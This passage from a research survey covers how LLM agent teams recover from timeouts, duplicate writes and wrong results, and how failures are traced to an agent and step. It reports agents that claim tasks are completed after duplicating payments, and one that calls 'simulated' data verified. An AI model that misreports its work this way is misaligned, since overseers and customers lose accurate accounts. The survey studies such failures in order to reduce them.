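| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

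After a lost response, these agents nearly always checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. That check fails when the original request is delayed, because its result isn't visible yet. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn, got a timeout, listed the recent posts and posted again. The first post then went through as well, and the agent reported the task as completed. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending also produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were waiting for a slow listing to update and did not allow for the request itself still being on its way.

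The 74% mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's tools lacked protection against repeated deliveries, rather than how well the models performed. A repeat causes no error that an agent could react to, and eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75%.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. The first refund request might never take effect, or it might take effect very late. If it never does, the agent must eventually send the refund again or the customer gets nothing. But until a very late request goes through, the agent observes exactly what it would if the request had never taken effect, so it sends the refund again and the customer gets two.

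A known maximum delay would solve this. When every late write took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking achieved 99% success without duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84% success, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Keys worked much better. In the original sandbox, only billing charges and one social platform accepted them. When Li added key support to every write that needed it, the duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4% across all the faults tested. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without a harness doing it for them.

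The remaining duplicates occurred when agents omitted or changed the key. After late writes, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none of these caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these retries caused a duplicate. Agents changed the key in only two retries, for example by adding `-retry1` to it, and both caused a duplicate. In this test, forgetting the key on the first attempt was far more common than changing it on a retry.

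The harness can also cause duplicates. When it automatically repeated failed calls before the model received the error, the rate of success without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Another harness came with a guarantee that it would check earlier writes before allowing a retry. With that guarantee, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help after late writes in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the harness couldn't detect late writes either.

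An evaluator can't rely on the agents' own reports to find these failures. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent ended by reporting the task as completed, even though the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that instruction, the rate of duplicates after late writes rose from 58% to 71% in a comparison of six models.

### Comparing each faulty run with a clean one

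An agent that can't do a task will also fail it after a timeout. To isolate recovery failures, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran every task twice with the same random seed, once cleanly and once with a fault. The main experiment tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, each as a single agent, on 12 workflows where the fault was a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the clean runs. When the clean run succeeded, they completed the matching faulty run without a duplicate only 46.7% of the time.

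Naive retry, the simplest recovery method in the paper, resends a failed call up to three times. It duplicated an action in 53.3% of runs. Adding an idempotency key to every write lowered the rate only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services used the keys. In those services the keys eliminated duplicates, with the rate falling from 60% to zero for subscription renewals and from 35% to zero for wire transfers. In five workflows with no protection against duplicates, every run produced one with or without a key.

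The average therefore depends heavily on which services the test includes. A shop can't use the 53% to estimate how often its own agents would pay twice. It has to find out whether its payment service honors keys, and for how long.

Counting duplicates also misses some bad decisions. An agent that resends a payment without checking whether the first request went through causes no harm if that request failed. *RetryBench* (2026) counts an unchecked retry as an error whether or not it creates a duplicate, which is the better test of the agent's judgment.

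### Wrong results that look right

A timeout at least signals to the agent that something went wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares explicit errors with results that are plausible but false. The study tested six models, a reasoning and a non-reasoning version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model worked alone on 24 multi-turn tasks from the function-calling leaderboard. The explicit faults were timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. The quiet fault was an altered result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

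Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a false value. The second figure overstates how often they noticed the false value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs, where the call had succeeded. If agents reported problems for unrelated reasons equally often in the false-value runs, they noticed the false value in about 44% of those runs.

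An LLM judge labeled whether the agent had noticed, based on the agent's text, and its labels matched a human's on 86% of a sample. An agent that noticed something but didn't write about it is therefore counted as having missed it.

Using reasoning versions of the models did not help, as they detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions. Telling two of the models to check every result barely changed their detection of false values, which was 59.6% with the instruction and 60.6% without it. *AgentCheck* (2026) also found that silent data faults, rather than crashes, were the main weakness of the five agent configurations it tested.

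End-state grading would have missed most of this. Runs with a false value matched the final state of a clean run 60.4% of the time, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. Kraishan's explanation is that a false value an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing the database. But in the refund team, the payment agent writes the amount it reads, so a false price would cost money.

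A stale list is another kind of wrong result. In LIMBO, agents that checked the list after a lost or misleading response and then resent the write caused duplicates in 13.4% of runs when the list was stale and 0.8% when it was current. The strongest models duplicated writes they couldn't check less often (13%) than writes they could check against a list (about 30%), because without a list they usually asked a human.

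### Recovering from the agent's own mistakes

So far the faults came from outside. To test whether agents can repair their own mistakes, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a study first titled *CUA-Recovery*, collected 619 failed runs by six models. Each model worked as a single agent that operated a computer through its screen. The test works as follows:

1. Reviewers find the mistake that made the run fail and repair unrelated earlier ones.
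2. Software replays the run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake.
3. The same model takes over from there, with no hint, with a warning that something went wrong, or with the location and type of the mistake.
4. The run counts as recovered only if it meets every requirement of the original task.

Without a hint, the agents noticed the mistake in 19.8% to 37.7% of cases, depending on the model. The best recovery rates were 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.7% for GPT 5.5. The three strongest models had a combined recovery rate of 18.0% with no hint, 24.3% with a warning and 36.8% when told where the mistake was. Finding the mistake is a large part of the problem, but most runs failed even when the agent was given its location.

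When the mistake was in a different application from the one on screen, in 67% of runs unaided agents corrected only what they could see and never returned to the mistake. A refund team would do the same if it sent the customer a corrected email but left the wrong payment in place.

No model recovered 25 steps after the mistake. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to agents losing sight of the original evidence, since they could see only their last 20 screenshots. But recovery was already rare at 20 steps, where the published rates imply five recoveries in 247 attempts, compared with none in 180 at 25 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 had only seven attempts at 25 steps, and an agent with its earlier 18% chance of recovery would fail all seven about a quarter of the time.

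All these mistakes had already caused a run to fail, so they are probably harder to repair than average. The rates shouldn't be used as the recovery rate in the three-state model.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent can return a computer to an earlier state. A screenshot can match that state even if a hidden file has changed, so they also check whether the original task can still be completed. They take a successful run that works every time they replay it, stop partway, and let an agent drift into an error. After the agent tries to recover, they replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts only if those actions still complete the task and the screen also matches.

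The test covered five models, again as single agents. When not asked to return to the earlier state, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rarely did so as they continued the task, and EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly asking for a return to that state raised success by 17.86 points on average. The low figure for unprompted recovery may leave out some successful repairs, though. An agent that repairs its mistake by another route may finish the task and still fail this test, because the old actions no longer fit.

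Bang and colleagues also added the recovery step to full tasks. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. They conclude that poor recovery can derail a run, and their examples support this. In one, an agent acted as if a font menu were open when a terminal window covered it. The averages are weaker evidence because they come from two runs per setting, and EvoCUA-32B's results varied by more than the drop.

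There is little evidence on how multi-agent systems recover from errors. Wang and colleagues read 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that agents responded to a problem in 34 of them, usually by making a new plan or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the error, typically because the agents changed their next action without correcting the assumption behind the error.

Restoring an agent's memory or files doesn't bring back money or emails that have left the system. The agents then need a compensating action, such as asking the customer to return 40 euros, but that can fail. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat a payment it no longer has a record of.

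### A test plan for the refund team

The test starts with a team that normally works, where the intake agent asks for "40 euros for one item in order 1182". The payment service is simulated. It has a ledger that only the grader can read, a list of recent refunds that the agents can read, and a clock that the harness controls. Each run contains one of these faults:

| Fault | What the agents see | What happened |
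|---|---|---|
| Timeout, request lost | A timeout and no refund in the list | No refund |
| Timeout, confirmation lost | The same timeout, but a refund in the list | 40 euros paid |
| Late success | The same timeout and, at first, no refund in the list | 40 euros paid after 90 seconds |
| Stale read | The same timeout and a list that is two minutes behind | 40 euros paid at once |
| Wrong but plausible amount | An item price of 56 euros, with no error | The item cost 40 euros |

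The evaluator should run each timeout fault with and without support for keys, and add clean runs from the same starting state. The agents also need a fair chance to notice the wrong price, and here the intake agent's message contains the 40 euros. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that some runs never show the agent any evidence against an injected error, or show it only after the damage. The evaluator should record when that evidence appeared, and not blame the payment agent for missing something it could not have known.

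The report should count:

- **Duplicates**: every refund in the ledger after the first, including any that the team later reverses. The harness must let delayed requests finish before it reads the ledger.
- **Missing refunds**: runs in which the customer gets nothing and no agent has escalated the case.
- **Undetected errors**: runs in which no agent mentions the wrong price or the extra payment, alongside the rate of false alarms in clean runs.
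- **Unrepaired effects**: the difference, in euros, between what the customer has at the end and the 40 euros owed.

Suppose a late success leads to a second payment of 40 euros. The run then has one duplicate. If the team notices and gets the money back, the run has no unrepaired effect. If the team reports success instead, the run also has one undetected error and an unrepaired loss of 40 euros.

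After a timeout, the agents can't tell whether a request was lost or is just late, so the correct response has to depend on what they do know. If the service accepts idempotency keys, the payment agent should retry with the original key. If it doesn't, the agent should check the list of refunds and stop if the refund is there. If the refund isn't there, the agent should send it again only if the service guarantees a maximum delay and the agent has waited that long, plus any delay in updating the list. Otherwise, the agent should escalate. When the price and the customer's figure disagree, the team should look up the order again and ask a person if the conflict remains.

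When escalating, a good agent gives a person the order number, the amount, the time of the attempt and any key, and says that the outcome is unknown. The orchestrator must not assign the payment to another agent in the meantime. The intake agent can tell the customer that the shop is checking the refund, but not that the refund has succeeded or failed.

A team that escalated every timeout would never pay twice, so the evaluator should also count escalations that a key or a visible refund would have made unnecessary. In some runs, the operator should leave the escalation unanswered, and the correct result is then an open case and no second payment. When Li tried this, the duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered, so the agents did not guess more often when they got no answer.

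## Finding where a failed run went wrong

Before a developer can fix the mistake behind a failed run, they have to find it, which most agents could not do in the recovery tests. When the refund team pays 480 euros instead of 40, the failed check concerns the payment, but the payment agent acted on the message it received. Rewriting that agent's instructions might leave the real fault in place. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution".

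### Symptom, decisive step and origin

The refund run had four steps: (1) the intake agent's message, (2) the lookup, (3) the payment and (4) the reviewer's approval.

The symptom is the step at which the failure becomes visible. Here it is step 3, when the wrong amount leaves the account.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The refund run would have succeeded if the intake agent had included the amount at step 1, or if the payment agent had asked for it at step 3. Step 1 is the decisive step because it came first.

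The origin is the earliest deviation that led to the failure, whatever caused it. In this run it is also step 1. But if the shop's web form had shortened the customer's message to "Please refund order 1182" before any agent saw it, the form would be the origin. An annotator required to name a responsible agent would then have to name one even though no agent had made a mistake.

### What a failure category is good for

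Many developers classify a failure before they try to locate it. The best-known list of failure types is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Experts derived its categories by reading about 150 traces from multi-agent systems. They revised the list until three annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

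MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely, checking incorrectly |

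A language model then labeled the full collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. According to Cemri and colleagues, the model matched human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is more informative because most modes are absent from most traces. Wang and colleagues assigned an average of 2.9 modes to each failed run they read, so an annotator who never marked any mode would match about 79% of the labels on those runs.

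The refund run fits at least three failure modes. The intake agent withheld information, the payment agent did not ask for clarification, and the reviewer checked incorrectly. All three labels are accurate, but only the first directly identifies the original omission.

A single label can also cover very different faults. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The errors in these runs began as 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. A developer who sees the label knows that a check missed an error, but to fix the check they still have to find out whether it should have looked at the source of a fact, the state of a database or the user's original request.

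Labels become more useful when a developer compares failed runs with successful ones. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of a single outage-diagnosis agent powered by Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 or GPT-OSS-120B. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Checking the same metric twice is normal in this work, so trying to eliminate repetition would probably help little.

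Incorrect verification was the failure mode whose rate differed most between failed and successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives rates of 66% in failed runs and 14% in successful ones for Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues list it first as a fatal flaw and later as a recoverable one. The rates don't show which is right, because the label depends partly on the outcome. When an agent checks and approves work that turns out to be wrong, the check counts as incorrect by definition.

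MAST also has gaps. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST was derived from systems in which agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some of its failure modes no longer arise, such as losing the shared conversation history. Other failures appear that MAST doesn't include, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

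### Who&When and the first attribution methods

Zhang, Yin and colleagues published the Who&When dataset to test attribution. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents on questions that require research. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for each question. These runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and some exceed 100 steps.

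Three experts read the logs and named one agent and one step for each run. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the runs, and the group discussed those until they agreed. Whether a step is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but the experts judged this from the logs, without rerunning the agents.

The researchers then tried three ways of having a language model do the same job:

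- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

With GPT-4o as the judge and no access to the correct answer, the results were:

| Method | Right agent, CaptainAgent | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, CaptainAgent | Right step, Magentic-One |
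|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short CaptainAgent runs, random guessing found the step where the run went wrong more often than any of the three methods did. The paper's best average accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, including tests where the judge knew the task's correct answer.

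### Current results on Who&When

The best results now come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method first reconstructs how information moved between steps, then looks for the error:

1. A model links each tool request to its result and each delegated job to the agent that carried it out. It also links steps in which an agent uses an earlier value or conclusion.
2. It divides a long trace into segments. When it examines one segment in full, it also gets summaries of the others.
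3. It lists steps that may conflict with the task.
4. It traces where each suspicious step got its information, and whether later steps used, amplified or corrected the result.
5. It selects the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one Who&When run, a web agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place. At step 19, the system answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. DeFA followed the links between the three steps, found that the ranking retrieved at step 12 was complete, and identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had.

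Deng and colleagues tested DeFA and seven earlier methods with three recent models as judges. This table compares DeFA with the simplest method, reading everything at once, for two of the models:

| Measure | All at once, GLM-5.2 | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeFA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 62.5% | 72.3% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| Exact step | 17.9% | 52.7% | 14.7% | 48.9% |
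| Within one step | 46.7% | 57.1% | 46.2% | 55.4% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 69.0% |

DeFA leads by about 35 points when only the exact step counts as correct, but by about 10 points when answers one step away also count. When answers up to three steps away count, the lead disappears for DeepSeek. Nearly a third of the simple method's answers were off by exactly one step. That would happen if the judge often numbered the steps differently from the answer key, although Deng and colleagues say they converted all step numbers before scoring.

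In a second comparison that adds to the doubt, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *LongRCA Bench*) ran five earlier methods on the same 184 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each method, including reading everything at once, found the exact step in 30% to 36% of runs. DeFA may well be the best method, but its lead over reading everything at once is probably smaller than the exact-step scores suggest.

### Longer traces

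Who&When's runs are short by current standards, and attribution is harder on longer ones. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was an early test that used 148 large traces from single agents and teams, with errors annotated by people. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at finding the errors.

LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, in which the errors arose naturally. The runs cover programming, travel planning, customer service and web tasks, and include both group chats and teams with fixed roles. Annotators marked the earliest decisive error that was never repaired, which was typically 48 steps before the end of the run.

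In one run, an agent planning a two-night trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered both nights. Later agents checked the budget and corrected a separate mistake in the sum, but not the hotel prices. The reviewer's check in the refund run failed in the same way.

The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its most relevant feature for teams retrieves the last instruction a suspected agent received and checks whether it already contained the error. For the refund, it would compare the payment call with the intake agent's message. In a test on 200 runs, removing this feature lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

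The same method identified the right agent in 51.1% of runs. Always choosing the agent most often at fault in each kind of task would have been right 40.3% of the time, so the method's advantage was only 10.8 percentage points.

People also found these runs difficult. When two annotators read the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed runs that remained unclear. A method that matched every final label would therefore agree with those labels far more often than most individual readers did.

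### When the label gives itself away

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers inject an error into a run, as in the fault-injection experiments, and use its position as the correct answer. Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, does this. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the exact step of the error in 76% to 80% of cases. But a model given the whole run at once already found it in 68% to 72%, compared with 15% to 18% on the original Who&When.

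Xu and Gao (2026) found a likely reason in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in a single step, with no access to the rest of the run. In Who&When Pro's runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the classifier picked the faulty step in all 311 cases, while GPT-4.1, which was given the whole trace, picked it in 58.8%. Such a classifier cannot detect, for example, that the agent announced it was ready to place a book it had never found.

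An even simpler clue was that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of the 311 runs, because the software that resumed the run did not record any more. Small judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, leaving the error unchanged, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9.

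Injected errors can also change which method looks best. On AFTraj, a dataset with both injected and natural failures, the word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The injected failures mostly came from different kinds of task than the natural ones, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who wants to debug real failures should choose a method by its results on natural ones.

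The scoring rule also has to be chosen carefully. In a third dataset, Aegis, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Under a rule that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When the answer had to contain exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### How errors traveled through 95 failed runs

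In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues looked for the error's origin instead of the decisive step. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, 88 from Who&When and seven from the human-labeled traces behind MAST. For each run, Claude recorded where the error began, which later steps reused it, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded. They required every position to refer to a step or line in the trace so that a reader could check it.

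In the Who&When runs, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. Many of these runs have only about nine steps, so the error was often in the first or second step. In ten runs, all by CaptainAgent teams, the manager caused the error at the start by handing its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. The intake agent's message is a mild case of the same fault.

The origin matched the human-labeled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it came earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the labeled step. If correcting that assumption would have saved the run, the human label should have been on the earlier step too, but reading the run isn't enough to tell whether it would have.

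In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent either had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one of these 60 runs, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

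Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Because the sample contains only failed runs, these figures don't measure how often agents overlook evidence in general.

Wang and colleagues also estimated, from reading the traces, which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of them. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have started again with the same faulty plan or instructions. Nobody reran the systems with the safeguards in place to test these estimates.

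The study has other limits. No human has checked Claude's labels yet, and the researchers left out seven very long traces and did not choose the rest at random. The tasks ran in sandboxes, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about errors that move money or send emails.

### When the harness fails

While checking the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, which then crashed. The experiment's software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

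A plain text search, without an LLM judge, found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of those 26 runs, the software had supplied the answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of these 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21.

Some of those labels may still identify a real mistake, because an agent can go wrong before an unrelated crash. But they probably don't identify the decisive step. Even if the web surfer had found the right page, the filter might still have stopped the orchestrator from answering.

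A developer should search traces for crashes, timeouts and answers that no agent wrote before asking which agent was at fault. The harness should record these events separately. Otherwise a team could spend weeks improving a web-browsing agent when the problem is how its software handles rejected requests.

### What single-agent studies add

Two larger studies of single agents, which also include successful runs, support the finding that errors start early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on command-line tasks. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses.

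The median failed run had 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7 and the first visible sign of it at about step 16. In one run, a GPT-5 agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

Mistakes were common in successful runs too, as 71% contained at least one that the agent recovered from. The agent responded to at least one sign of an error in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs. This suggests that responding to these signs matters a great deal, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because in failed runs the researchers counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, which was typically one step after the decisive error.

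*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Its benchmark, TRAVERSE, marks a run's first mistake, meaning the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. This mistake need not be decisive, since agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained one.

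About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up over several weak decisions. A method that must pick one step will give a misleadingly precise answer for these runs.

### Testing an attribution by replay

The definition of a decisive step suggests a direct test, which is to correct the step and see whether the run succeeds. Xu and Gao mention DoVer, a method that edits the blamed step and reruns the system. REPA's search for a disabled agent, which restored one agent at a time, used similar logic. For the refund run, an evaluator could test the intake agent's message like this:

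1. Restore the database and every agent's memory to their state just before the message.
2. Replace "refund order 1182" with "refund 40 euros for one item in order 1182", and change nothing else.
3. Let the agents continue, and grade the end state.
4. Repeat this 20 times.
5. Do another 20 replays from the same point with the original message.

As in the recovery tests, the payment service has to be simulated.

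The replays with the original message show how often the run succeeds by chance, like the second clean run in fault injection. Suppose the payment agent asks for the missing amount 30% of the time. The run then succeeds in about 6 of 20 replays with nothing corrected. If it succeeds in 18 of 20 with the complete message, the message clearly matters. A single replay would show very little. If an evaluator made one harmless change at each of ten steps that hadn't caused the failure, and replayed the run once for each change, there would be a 97% chance that at least one replay succeeded and made its step look decisive.

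The correction must use only what the agent could have known. Replacing the payment of 480 euros with one of 40 would make the run succeed every time, but the payment agent had never seen the 40 figure. A fair correction would have the agent ask about the amount. Without this rule, an evaluator could make the last step of any research task look decisive by inserting the right answer.

Several steps may pass the test. The decisive step is the earliest of these, even if correcting a later one makes more replays succeed. For example, if sending the complete message at step 1 led to success in 18 of 20 replays and asking for the amount at step 3 led to success in all 20, step 1 would still be decisive. A developer might reasonably repair both steps.

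Independent faults cause more trouble. Suppose the intake agent also sends the final confirmation to the wrong customer:

| Correction before the replay | Refund | Confirmation goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 euros | Wrong customer | Fails |
| First message | 40 euros | Wrong customer | Fails |
| Recipient of the confirmation | 480 euros | Right customer | Fails |
| Both | 40 euros | Right customer | Passes |

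Neither correction saves the run alone, so a test that corrects one step at a time would wrongly find neither step at fault. Comparing the individual end-state checks avoids this mistake, because the first correction fixes the amount and the second fixes the recipient. The problem is not rare, since Wang and colleagues recorded a second independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs, including eight harness faults.

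Agents in a real replay will make new mistakes and repeat old ones, so a failed replay does not prove that the corrected step was harmless. The formal definition avoids this difficulty by assuming that every action after the corrected step is also correct.

### When to trust a judge's reading

Testing all 30 steps of a run, with 20 replays of each correction and 20 of each original step, would take 1,200 partial runs. If an LLM judge first narrowed the search to three steps, 120 would be enough. A judge can be useful for this even if its first choice is usually wrong, provided the faulty step is often among the three.

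An evaluator should first compare the judge with trivial guesses. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on TRAVERSE, and none found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the programming or computer-use runs. They report that the models were much better at telling whether a run had failed at all, with F1 scores of up to 88.2% on computer use. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that had failed with the share of failed runs that the judge flagged.

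But 75% of the computer-use runs had failed, so calling every run a failure would give an F1 of 85.7%. Two of the six judges scored below that. Calling every programming run a failure would give 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 scored higher, with 69.9%. It flagged 82% of the failed programming runs but also many successful ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed runs.

The human labels deserve a look as well, because a judge can't be more trustworthy than the labels used to test it:

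| Study | What annotators marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Decisive step | Each expert unsure about 15–30% of runs before discussion |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Earliest unrepaired decisive error | Same step in 40.3% of pairs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Decisive error and later stages | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Rahman and colleagues | First mistake | Kappa of 0.73 |
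| Wang and colleagues | Origin | No human check; same step as the Who&When label in 45% of runs |

Agreement in the study by Zhao and colleagues may be high partly because both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6 and could agree by accepting the same suggestion. The low agreement on LongRCA Bench was measured on much longer runs.

Training a judge on good labels can help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on human-labeled runs and report that it located first mistakes better than the much larger models. Given Xu and Gao's results, such a score could come from clues in the labels. In a more convincing test, Scout chose among several attempts at the same task. This test is more convincing because whether the chosen attempt succeeded doesn't depend on how anyone labeled its steps. On Terminal-Bench, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the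 time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout led the best untrained judge by only 0.6 points. Both benchmark tests used single agents.

A judge's verdicts on teams of agents are more reliable when totalled over many runs. In the original Who&When tests, all three methods did poorly on individual runs, but each correctly identified the web surfer as the Magentic-One agent that human annotators blamed most often. Such totals can help a developer decide which agent to examine first. However, adding runs does not remove a bias that the judge shares with the annotators. If both blame the web surfer for crashes caused by the content filter, their totals will agree and still be wrong.

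A developer can trust a judge more when software can check the evidence the judge cites. For the refund, a useful verdict would quote the customer's request for 40 euros and the intake agent's message, which omitted that figure. Software can confirm that both quotations are in the trace and use a procedural rule to confirm that no agent asked for the amount before the payment. If the verdict is only that the payment agent "failed to verify the refund", the developer has little reason to believe the judge found the cause.
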